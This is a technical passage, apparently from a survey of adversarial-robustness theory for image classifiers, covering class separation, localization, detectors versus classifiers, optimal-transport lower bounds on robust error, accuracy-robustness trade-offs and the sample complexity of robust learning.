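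MNIST and CIFAR-10 pass the separation test even with random labels, which define no real classes. On CIFAR-10, the average training image is 0.479 from the nearest image with a different label, and 0.476 when the labels are random. Most of the measured separation on CIFAR-10 is there because any two photographs in the sample are far apart.

A sample can be badly misleading about how far apart two classes are. Dark and light images, for example, form two classes that touch, and the usual perturbation budget is enough to turn nearly every dark image light. Yet among 50,000 images of uniform noise, the closest pair with one dark and one light image would be about 0.92 apart, nearly 15 times the 0.062 required.

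Yang and colleagues also trained standard networks with access to the test images. Under attack, these networks were 99.98% accurate on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. The same training method reached only about 42% on CIFAR-10 test images that the network had not seen. A standard network can therefore represent a function that resists attack around thousands of given images, but the experiment does not show whether one can do so around new images.

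### Does robustness require a small volume?

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, looked for conditions on the whole distribution, and they allowed for some error. They assume that all inputs lie in the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, with a margin between the data and the edge of the ball. A class with distribution q is localized, with constants C, ε and δ, if there is a set S for which

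$$q(S)\ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-\varepsilon d}.$$

They prove that localization is necessary for robustness. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at an ℓ2 budget of ε, at least one class is localized with the same ε and δ, and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If all K classes are equally common, every class is localized with Kδ in place of δ. The proof has three steps:

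1. The robust error is an average over classes, so at least one class has a robust error of at most δ. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to this class.
2. A member of the class is safe only if every point within ε of it is also in A. Call the set of such points the core of A. The core holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. Adding a ball of radius ε around every point of the core gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a lower bound on the volume of such sums, then implies that the core has at most (1 − ε)ᵈ times the volume of A, which is at most e^(−εd) times that volume.

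Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localized, since people classify them robustly. The estimates of λ for image classes also support this.

However, the margin assumption already implies much of the condition. With a margin of 0.1, all the data lie in a ball of radius 0.9, which for d = 3,072 has less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the volume of the unit ball. Any distribution inside it, even a uniform one, is localized for ε = 0.1.

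Suppose, for example, that a flat cut through the centre divides the smaller ball into two classes, each spread evenly over its half. The classes are localized and do not overlap, but a typical point is only about 0.016 from the cut. Each point can be paired with its mirror image across the cut. The midpoint of a pair is almost always within 0.1 of both points, so every classifier fails on at least one of them. No classifier can therefore have a robust error much below the 50% achieved by guessing.

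When data reach the edge of the input space, robustness doesn't require localization. For example, in one task an image's label depends only on whether its first value is above one half. Each class fills half of the cube, yet few images have an adversarial example at small perturbation budgets. A class's volume therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a robust classifier exists.

### The condition that suffices

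Pal and colleagues give a simpler reason why localization is not enough. All the classes could occupy the same small set, and then even an accurate classifier might not exist. Their stronger condition also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under this condition, there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ.

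The robust classifier assigns label k to every point that is within ε of S_k and more than ε from all the other sets, and it can assign any label to the remaining points. If an input lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from the other sets, a perturbation of length at most ε cannot move it out of the region with label k. The adversary can therefore succeed only on the fraction δ of inputs outside S_k and the fraction γ within 2ε of another class's set.

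This proof does not use the volume of the sets. Its condition is a version of the 2ε separation that the nearest-class rule relies on, but it allows a small share of exceptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the condition generally intractable to check for real image classes, because checking it requires knowing how far apart the distributions are.

The 2ε is necessary in general, although Pal and colleagues suspect that a better construction could replace it with ε. Suppose that each of two equally likely classes consists of a single point, and that these points are 1.5ε apart. Neither point is within ε of the other, but the halfway point is within ε of both, so every classifier has a robust error of at least one half.

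Pal and colleagues give an example of a class that escapes the impossibility theorem for the sphere. Class 1 is clustered around a point P on the unit sphere, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 has no upper limit, so the theorem's bound gives no guarantee. They draw the boundary at distance 0.1, which gives a robust error of about 25% for a budget of 0.05. A boundary at 0.8 is much more robust. For d = 3,072, nearly all of class 2 is about a quarter-turn (1.57) from P, so a budget of 0.7 makes only about 0.004% of class 2 vulnerable, and none of class 1.

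Another example has data near low-dimensional linear subspaces, which are flat sets through the origin. The first coordinate is almost exactly zero in class 1, the second is almost exactly zero in class 2, and all other coordinates are uniform between −1 and 1. These subspaces cross, so the classes are not fully separated. But a member of class 1 is close to class 2 only if its second coordinate is also near zero. In any dimension, the robust error is at most about 2ε, where ε is the ℓ2 budget, or about 2% for a budget of 0.01.

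### A certified classifier for subspaces

Pal and colleagues also built a classifier for data that lie near several subspaces, one for each class. It tries to reconstruct an input x from a few training images. If the training images are the columns of a matrix M, it looks for weights c that minimize

$$\|c\|_1+\frac{\tau}{2}\,\|x-Mc\|_2^2 .$$

The term ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which favours using few images, and τ controls how closely the reconstruction must match x.

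This problem has an equivalent geometric form. The vectors whose inner product with every training image lies between −1 and 1 form a many-sided solid, with two flat boundaries for each training image. For an input x, the classifier finds the point of this solid nearest to τx and takes a majority vote among the training images whose boundaries contain that point. All inputs whose nearest points lie on the same face receive the same label. These inputs fill a polyhedron that can extend far in some directions, so the certificate covers some perturbations with large ℓ2 norm.

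On MNIST digits scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1, the subspace classifier was about 97% accurate, while the ordinary networks of Yang and colleagues exceeded 99%. Pal and colleagues compared it with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input and certifies a ball around it. Smoothing certified fewer than one digit in ten beyond a radius of about 0.06. Perturbations of length about 0.4 inside the polyhedra fooled the smoothed network on more than nine digits in ten, but they cannot change the subspace classifier's answers.

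The comparison favours the subspace classifier because it uses only perturbations that this classifier is certified to resist. The smoothing certificate also used only 100 noisy copies per image, which limits the certified radius to about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. Computing the largest ball inside a polyhedron exactly generally takes too much computation, so Pal and colleagues added smoothing to their classifier to certify it against all small ℓ2 perturbations. Their method also assumes that clean training images lie exactly on the subspaces, and they acknowledge that real datasets might not have this structure.

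### Answering "don't know"

If the classifier may decline to answer, classes only need to be more than ε apart. The classifier can label the inputs that belong to a class and answer "don't know" everywhere else. An adversary with budget ε can then move an input out of its class but not into another. The impossibility theorem for the cube does not cover such a classifier.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) defines a detector as a classifier that can abstain. A detector is robust on an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every perturbed version of x within the budget, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Rejecting the unperturbed x counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected every input would count as robust.

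When the adversary's ℓ2 budget is 0.5, the ordinary classifier has a robust error of about 92% on the dark and light images. A detector can place a "don't know" band of width 0.5 between the classes, so that no permitted perturbation crosses it. But about 61% of unperturbed images fall inside the band, so the detector's robust error is about 61%. The ordinary classifier has exactly the same robust error when the budget is 0.25.

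Tramèr proves that this factor of two holds in general. Any detector that is robust at ε can be turned into a classifier that is at least as robust at ε/2. If the detector accepts an input x′, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the detector accepts and uses the detector's label for that input. If x′ is within ε/2 of an input x on which the detector is robust, the search must succeed, because the detector accepts x. Anything the search finds is within ε of x, so its label is correct. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

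The converse uses a detector that rejects an input whenever a robust classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2. Suppose an adversary perturbs x by at most ε and the classifier mislabels the result. The point halfway back to x is within ε/2 of both x and the perturbed input. A classifier robust at ε/2 labels this point correctly, so the detector finds two different labels and rejects the perturbed input. However, the detector's accuracy on unperturbed inputs may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

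The search may take an infeasible amount of computation when the detector is a neural network, so Tramèr's result does not provide a practical classifier. It does show that limits on robust classifiers also apply to detectors if they hold regardless of computing time. These include limits on the number of training examples, because the construction needs no further training.

Tramèr used the reduction to check the robustness claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims would imply a classifier much more robust than the best known at the time. One detector's results amounted to 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. Another detector was claimed to be robust on MNIST at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.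 Most of the evaluations had not used attacks designed for the specific detector, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

Certified results, which don't depend on how strong an attack is, closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a leading classifier had 39% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

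### People as robust classifiers

Pal and colleagues and Tramèr treat human vision as evidence that a robust classifier exists for photographs. If they are right, the classes must also be separated. If people correctly label every image within ε of any cat or dog photograph, no cat photograph can be within 2ε of a dog photograph, because people would have to give the image halfway between them both labels. This is better evidence of separation than distances between sampled images, because it also covers the images in between.

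Pal and colleagues make the weaker observation that a slightly perturbed image of a dog does not look like a cat. This supports a separation of only ε between the two classes, because an image between them might look like neither. That separation would be enough for a detector but not for a classifier that must label every image.

Some experiments have tested how robust people are to adversarial perturbations. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, matched vision models to the early stages of human vision, then made perturbations that transferred well between the models. These perturbations influenced which label people chose when they had limited time to respond. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that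 perturbations influenced people, though they note that human perception does not generally show the brittleness of artificial networks.

Influencing people's choices is a much weaker effect than making a network fail. A perturbation can make a wrong answer slightly more common while most people still give the right one, so a majority vote would still be right. People who can look for as long as they like may also be more robust than people who have to hurry. But the experiments may underestimate human vulnerability, since their perturbations were generated using networks.

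Other researchers have asked whether people can predict a network's mistakes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports reliable agreement between people and machines on images that included television static, handwritten digits and photographs of objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this. In its experiments, agreement was weak, varied widely between people and images, and fell to near chance after controls for factors such as the choice of images and answer options. This dispute has little bearing on whether a robust classifier exists, because a person can guess a network's wrong answer without believing it.

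People also make mistakes without any adversary. Pal and colleagues give the example of a badly written 5 that could be taken for a 6. If the same image can be either digit, the distance between the classes is zero, and no classifier can label that image correctly every time.

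## What is the lowest robust error that a data distribution allows?

When members of two classes lie within 2ε of each other, no classifier can be perfectly robust, but the lowest possible robust error may still be small. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived an exact formula for this minimum when the two classes are equally common. They used optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. The formula uses the corrupted-instance definition of robust error and covers every classifier, including those with no ordinary error.

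### Pairing the two classes

Pair off all of class A with all of class B, in any way at all. If two partners are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move either of them to their midpoint, so the classifier fails on at least one of the two. If a share M of the pairs are that close, the robust error is at least M/2, and the strongest bound comes from the pairing with the largest M. In the language of transport, moving an input to its partner costs 0 if the distance is at most 2ε and 1 otherwise. Let D_ε be the lowest average cost of any pairing, so that the largest M is 1 − D_ε. The theorem states that some classifier achieves the bound, so the lowest possible robust error is

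$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\varepsilon\big].$$

When ε = 0, the lowest robust error is the ordinary error of the Bayes classifier. It reaches one half, no better than guessing, when moving each point by at most 2ε can turn one class into the other.

For example, suppose eight equally likely inputs lie on a line, with class A at 0, 1, 2 and 6 and class B at 3, 7, 8 and 12. The budget is 1, so inputs of different classes conflict if they are at most 2 apart. There are four conflicts (1 with 3, 2 with 3, 6 with 7 and 6 with 8), and they involve six of the eight inputs. But every conflict includes 3 or 6, and each of those can have only one partner, so pairing the A inputs with the B inputs gives at most two conflicting pairs out of four. This makes D_ε one half and the lowest robust error 25%.

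The classifier that answers "A" below 4.5 and "B" above it achieves this. It is wrong on 3 and 6, but no permitted change makes it wrong on any other input.

For finite data, such a classifier exists because of the König–Egerváry theorem on matchings. According to this theorem, the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no input equals the smallest number of inputs whose removal leaves no conflicts. In the example, the inputs to remove are 3 and 6. Once they are removed, the remaining inputs of the two classes are more than 2ε apart, and the nearest-class rule classifies all of them correctly. For continuous distributions, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem instead.

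### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose the two classes are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than the length ‖μ‖, the lowest robust error is

$$R^*_\varepsilon=\Phi\Big(-\frac{\|\mu\|-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big),$$

and for larger budgets it is one half. To see why no classifier can do better, let the adversary move every input by ε towards the other class's mean. This produces two Gaussian classes whose means are each only ‖μ‖ − ε from the midpoint, and the formula is the Bayes error for telling them apart. The flat boundary halfway between the original means achieves this error, because an ℓ2 change of length ε brings an input at most ε closer to it.

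The lowest robust error depends heavily on the norm used to measure perturbations. Let d = 3,072 and σ = 1, and let every coordinate of μ be 0.04. Then ‖μ‖ = 0.04√d ≈ 2.22, and the lowest ordinary error is 1.3%. An ℓ2 budget of 0.03 raises the minimum to only 1.4%. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 lets the adversary shift every coordinate by 0.03, which reduces each mean from 0.04 to 0.01. The effective length of μ falls to 0.55, and the lowest robust error rises to 29%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, the adversary can make the two classes identical.

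A classifier that reads only one coordinate errs 48% of the time. The best classifier adds up all the coordinates. For the class with mean μ, this total has a mean of about 123 and a standard deviation of 55, because the mean grows in proportion to d and the standard deviation only in proportion to √d. But the adversary's effect on the total also grows in proportion to d. Moving each coordinate by 0.03 reduces the mean total by 92, to about 31. If a single coordinate with mean 2.22 separated the classes equally well, the same adversary could raise the error only from 1.3% to 1.4%.

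When the coordinates of μ are positive but unequal, the best ℓ∞ attack reduces each mean μ_i by ε, or to zero if μ_i is smaller than ε. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best classifier then weights each coordinate by its reduced mean. It therefore ignores every coordinate whose mean is at most ε, even though those coordinates would be useful without an adversary.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

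In the example with equal means, the classifier that adds up the coordinates has the lowest ordinary error and also the lowest robust error at every ℓ∞ budget below 0.04. The adversary makes the task harder, but this example has no conflict between accuracy and robustness of the kind researchers often describe, where a classifier can improve one only by giving up some of the other. Bhagoji and colleagues show that a single classifier is also best at every budget when the adversary's norm matches the shape of the noise, as ℓ2 does when the noise is equally strong in all directions.

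A conflict appears if one coordinate is much more informative than the others. Suppose the first coordinate of μ is 1 and the other 3,071 are still 0.04. The table gives the errors of three classifiers, each the best possible for one ℓ∞ budget.

| Best classifier for | Weight on first coordinate | Weight on each other coordinate | Ordinary error | Robust error, ε = 0.03 | Robust error, ε = 0.05 |
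|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.8% | 18.3% | 54.6% |
| ε = 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 2.5% | 13.2% | 29.1% |
| ε = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 15.9% | 16.6% | 17.1% |

A budget of 0.05 is enough to erase the signal in all the weak coordinates, so the best classifier for that budget uses only the first coordinate. Dropping the others raises the ordinary error from 0.8% to 15.9%.

The example by Tsipras and colleagues, with one fairly reliable coordinate and many weak ones of mean size η, works in the same way. Once the adversary has shifted every weak coordinate by 2η, only the first coordinate distinguishes attacked +1 inputs from genuine −1 inputs. It is +1 in 70% of the attacked inputs and 30% of the genuine ones, so any set of inputs is at most 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as common among the attacked inputs as among the genuine ones. A classifier that wrongly answers +1 on 1% of genuine −1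 inputs can therefore correctly answer +1 on at most 2.3% of attacked +1 inputs.

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers, but the argument depends only on the classifier's accuracy, so the conflict exists for every classifier on that data. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an error of 30% with or without the adversary, and no classifier can have a lower robust error once the adversary's budget reaches η.

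Ordinary accuracy also conflicts with robustness for the eight inputs on a line. A classifier that is right on all of them must answer "A" at 2 and 6 and "B" at 3 and 7. The adversary can then move 2 to 3, 3 to 2, 6 to 7 and 7 to 6, so the robust error is at least 50%. The classifier with the lowest robust error, 25%, has an ordinary error of 25%.

Other conflicts result from restricting the kind of classifier. Morris and colleagues describe a problem from Nakkiran on which every linear classifier has either a high ordinary error or a high robust error. Nakkiran attributed this to a conflict between robustness and simplicity, and held that a more complex classifier could keep both errors low.

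If the classes are more than 2ε apart, the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy disappears, because the nearest-class rule makes no errors of either kind. Photographs are probably close to this case at the perturbation sizes usually tested, given how accurately people label them. The loss of ordinary accuracy that often comes with adversarial training would then result from the training or the network rather than from a limit set by the data.

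### How far the best boundary moves

Morris and colleagues study the conflict geometrically, by bounding the distance between the decision boundary of a classifier with the lowest robust error and that of the Bayes classifier. The distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it may have corners. The result holds for two classes, within any bounded region, and for an adversary limited by any norm. It assumes that the class densities vary smoothly enough near the Bayes boundary, and that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary.

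Pydi and Jog solved a one-dimensional case that illustrates the smooth bound. Both classes are Gaussian with mean zero, but their standard deviations differ. If these are 1 and 2, the Bayes classifier assigns inputs between −1.36 and 1.36 to the narrower class. The best boundaries move out to ±1.53 for a budget of 0.1 and to ±2.35 for a budget of 0.5, so the shift is roughly twice the budget. The smaller shift raises the ordinary error only from 33.9% to 34.1%, because it mislabels only a thin strip near the Bayes boundary, where the two classes are almost equally likely.

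The bound is less reassuring in high dimensions because its constant may be large. Morris and colleagues find that, for a smooth boundary, the constant typically grows in proportion to d. In the example with one strong coordinate, a typical point on the Bayes boundary is at an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.7 from the best boundary for ε = 0.05. This distance is about 15 times ε, and the ordinary error is 20 times as high. So a boundary shift of order ε does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy.

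Morris and colleagues also prove a version for training on a finite sample, but it requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.03, this is more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ examples, even without the constant factors.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, looking at pairs of inputs is not enough to find the lowest robust error. Suppose three equally likely inputs, each from a different class, form a triangle with sides of length 1. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.55, the adversary can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier can be robustly right on only one of the three, so its lowest robust error is two thirds. A randomized classifier can lower this to one half by picking each of the two labels half of the time wherever the adversary can bring two inputs together. At a budget of 0.6, the adversary can move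 all three inputs to the centre of the triangle. The probabilities of the three labels there add up to 1, so the robust error is at least two thirds even for a randomized classifier.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, turn this reasoning into a general method for finite datasets. They build a conflict hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two inputs. A set of inputs from different classes forms a link if the adversary can move all of them to the same point. Let p_v be the probability of input v, and let q_v be the lowest probability, over all permitted perturbations, with which the classifier gives v its right label. The highest possible robust accuracy is then the solution of a linear program:

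$$\max_{q\ge 0}\ \sum_v p_v q_v\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{v\in e} q_v\le 1\ \text{ for every link } e.$$

For two classes, this gives the same answer as the pairing formula, and random choices do not help.

The full program is impractical because ten classes of 5,000 images each give about 10³⁷ possible links. Dai and colleagues keep only the links that join at most a chosen number m of inputs. Dropping the other links removes constraints, which can only raise the computed accuracy, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the robust error. It is also the exact lowest robust error for an easier task in which the classifier receives, along with each input, a list of m labels that includes the right one. To check how loose the lower bound is, they also computed an upper bound on the lowest robust error. The two bounds were nearly equal at the budgets that researchers use in practice.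 Combining the answers for each pair of classes gave a very loose bound.

These results are about error counts, but networks are usually trained on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the method to quadratic loss and to a family of losses that includes both error counting and cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, the constraints stay the same, and the average of log q_v replaces the average of q_v.

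The best classifier can depend on whether we minimize error or cross-entropy. Suppose two inputs conflict, one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. To minimize error, a classifier should always choose the more likely label where they meet, which gives an error of 0.1. But its cross-entropy is infinite, because it gives the other label zero probability. Giving the labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 achieves the lowest cross-entropy, about 0.33. A lower bound on error is also a valid lower bound on cross-entropy, but here it would be only 0.1. García Trillos and García Trillos likewise obtained tighter bounds in their experiments by working with cross-entropy directly.

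### Computed bounds for images

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest robust error for pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images per class. They marked each pair of images from different classes as conflicting if the images were at most 2ε apart, then found the largest possible set of conflicting pairs. On the same images, they attacked networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations.

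The networks' robust error was above the computed minimum, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, because a stronger attack might find more errors in the networks. Adversarial training stopped converging above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 had the lowest limit even though its classes were the furthest apart and its computed minimum reached 50% at a far larger budget than on the other datasets. When Dai and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with their bounds for many classes, they found a much larger gap than in the two-class case.

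For ℓ∞ budgets, the computed minimum robust error is mostly zero. Pydi and Jog used 5,000 images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes and found that the minimum stayed at zero up to a budget of 40/255, five times the usual budget. On MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues found a minimum of almost zero until the budget reached 0.5, at which an adversary can turn every image the same uniform grey.

A minimum robust error of zero on a sample means only that some classifier can classify those particular images correctly under every allowed perturbation. The classifier with the lowest true robust error has, on average, that same error on a random sample, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well. The computed minimum is therefore, on average, no higher than the true limit, and can be far below it.

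The gap between the computed minimum and the true limit is extreme in the first Gaussian example, where every coordinate of μ is 0.04. An ℓ2 budget of 2.22 makes the two classes indistinguishable, so the true limit is 50%. But in a sample of 2,000 inputs per class, the closest two inputs from different classes are about 73 apart. The computed minimum would therefore remain zero until the budget exceeded 36, even though every classifier has an ordinary error of at least 1.3%.

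Photographs in a sample are far apart, so some of the gap between trained networks and the computed bounds may come from the sample rather than the networks. More images would reduce this effect, but no realistic number would fill the space between them in thousands of dimensions.

Pydi and Jog tried to fill the space between images by replacing each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, this raised the lower bound on robust error from zero to 25%. But the clouds' standard deviation in every coordinate was half the average distance between images of the two classes. For two images that far apart, the clouds overlap so much that even the best classifier errs on about 16% of inputs without any adversary. On 32×32 colour images, this noise is several times larger than the whole brightness range. The 25% is therefore a limit for classifying extremely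 noisy images, and we can infer little from it about the limit for clean photographs.

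## Can a robust classifier be learned from available data and computation?

Even when a distribution allows a classifier with very low robust error, a learner may not be able to find one. The learner doesn't know the distribution. It has only N labelled examples and limited computing time, and either may be too little.

### One example or √d examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with means θ and −θ and independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. θ has ℓ2 length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, while σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the noise in any one coordinate can therefore be much larger than the signal.

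One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the product as the weights of a linear classifier. With high probability, this classifier has an error of at most 1%. One example also gives 1% robust error for ℓ∞ budgets ε up to ¼d^(−1/4). For budgets between that and ¼, the learner can reach 1% robust error by averaging on the order of ε²√d such products, each from a different example.

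No learning algorithm can do much better. Suppose that σ is a constant times d^(1/4) and that the coordinates of θ are random draws from a standard Gaussian. If N is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d, every algorithm has an average robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is close to random guessing.

With d = 3,072, σ = 4.5 and every coordinate of θ equal to 1 or −1, a classifier built from the true θ makes almost no errors, even against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. A classifier built from one example has an ordinary error of about 0.5% but a robust error of about 42%. Its weights have an average magnitude of 3.7, compared with 1 for the true coordinates, because most of each weight is noise from the training example. In the weighted sum of a new input's coordinates, this noise mostly cancels, and the sum averages 3,072 in favour of the right class. But the adversary moves every coordinate against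 the sign of its weight, which removes about 2,825 from that sum. Averaging four examples reduces the noise in the weights and lowers the robust error to about 0.6%.

The lower bound comes from the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ after N examples. Let z be the average of the values of θ that are still plausible, weighted by their probability. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs are Gaussian with the same spread in both classes, with mean z for the positive class and −z for the negative class. The adversary subtracts z from every positive input and adds z to every negative one. Both classes are then centred on zero, and nothing in the training data helps to tell them apart. This attack stays within the budget if no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value. A typical coordinate of z has size √(N/(σ² + N)), so the attack works until N reaches roughly ε²σ²/ln d, where σ² is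 of order √d. The adversary doesn't need to know θ or the classifier, and the same perturbation defeats every learner that trained on those examples.

The growth with √d is slow, and the gap in this model is small for images of ordinary size. In the worked example, the gap is between one training example and four. If ε = 0.25 and σ grows as d^(1/4) from the same starting point, the lower bound rules out learning from a single example only once d reaches about a million.

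The gap also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. As before, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers need √d examples to be robust, up to a logarithmic factor. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so it is robust after one example. Adding a similar thresholding layer to networks greatly reduced the number of images they needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

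CIFAR-10 networks show the kind of training data shortage the theory describes. An adversarially trained network classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as training images were added. These results depend on the one training method used as well as on the data, so they don't show how many images the best possible learner would require.

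### Counting the candidates

The number of examples needed also has a general upper bound. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, assume that the true distribution belongs to a known family and that every member of the family has a robust classifier. The learner lists one robust classifier for each member and picks the one with the lowest robust error on a sample of N examples. The probability that a bad candidate has low robust error on the sample falls exponentially with N, so N only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the family has 2^d members, on the order of d examples are enough.

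For infinite families, a list of candidates that includes a close match for every member is enough. If a neural generator produces each class, the number of examples required is at most on the order of the generator's number of weights times its number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound is far from exponential in d, but it would exceed ten million examples for a generator with a million weights and ten layers.

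Without restrictions on the distribution, even this kind of guarantee fails. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, describe exponentially many points that are far apart from one another, each with an arbitrary label. A classifier that gives each point's label to its whole neighbourhood is perfectly robust. But one point's label gives no information about the others, so a learner has to see a large share of the points.

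### Learners that step outside the class

Learning theory usually restricts the functions instead of the distribution. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers in the plane, for example, can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but no four points allow all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. For ordinary accuracy, a class is learnable from a finite number of examples, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The learner can choose the member of the class that makes the fewest errors on the sample. A learner that always outputs a member of the class is called proper.

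Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that proper learning can fail when the goal is robustness. Their counterexample uses functions with isolated flaws:

1. Place 3N points so far apart that their ε-neighbourhoods do not overlap. The true label of every point is +1.
2. For every choice of N of these points, the class contains one function. It answers +1 everywhere except at one spot in the neighbourhood of each chosen point, where it answers −1. No two functions share a spot.
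3. The VC dimension is at most one. If some function answers −1 at both of two spots, no other function answers −1 at either, so the class cannot label the pair in all four ways.
4. Now pick one function and draw the examples evenly from the 2N points near which it has no flaw. That function has zero robust error.
5. A sample of N examples shows the learner at most N of the 2N points in use. A proper learner must output a function with N flaws. It can keep them away from the points it has seen, but it can't tell which of the unseen points are in use.

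At least about half of the flaws then fall near points in use, so the average robust error is at least about 25%. The published theorem guarantees a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Combining such classes for every N gives a single class, still with VC dimension at most one, that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it is given.

In steps 1 to 5, a learner that may choose a function outside the class can output the function that labels every input +1, which has no flaws. Montasser and colleagues proved that such an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, for every set of allowed perturbations. It trains members of the class on small subsets of the sample, each time giving more weight to the perturbed inputs that earlier members misclassified, and then takes a majority vote. The vote is correct on every allowed perturbation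 of every training example. It also generalizes to new inputs, because a small subset of the examples determines it completely.

If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, this learner needs at most on the order of VC × VC*/a examples, up to logarithmic factors, where a is the allowed robust error. VC* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and functions exchanged. It can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension, but for linear classifiers both are of order d, so the bound is of order d²/a. Finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learnability, and the paper left open exactly which property determines whether a class is robustly learnable.

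Adversarial training is a proper method because it searches for one network of a fixed design with low worst-case loss on the training set. The theorem shows that achieving this does not guarantee low worst-case loss on new inputs, even for a very simple class. But the theorem relies on a class of functions with hand-placed flaws, so it cannot settle whether proper learning also fails for the functions that image networks compute.

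### An error that more data does not remove

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, assume no particular class of functions, only that labels vary smoothly. Let p(x) be the probability that an input at x belongs to the positive class. They assume that inputs fill the unit cube with a density between two positive constants, and that ambiguous inputs are rare, so that p is within t of one half for at most a share of order t^α of inputs. In a simple case, p changes at most in proportion to distance and α = 1. The best guarantee that any learner can give for its robust error at an ℓ2 budget ε, above the error of the Bayes classifier, is then of order

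$$N^{-2/(d+2)}+\varepsilon .$$

Ordinary classification has the same first term. Halving this term takes 64 times as many examples when d = 10 and more than 10⁴⁶² times as many when d = 3,072. Smoothness alone is therefore far too weak an assumption for learning from raw pixels, with or without an adversary.

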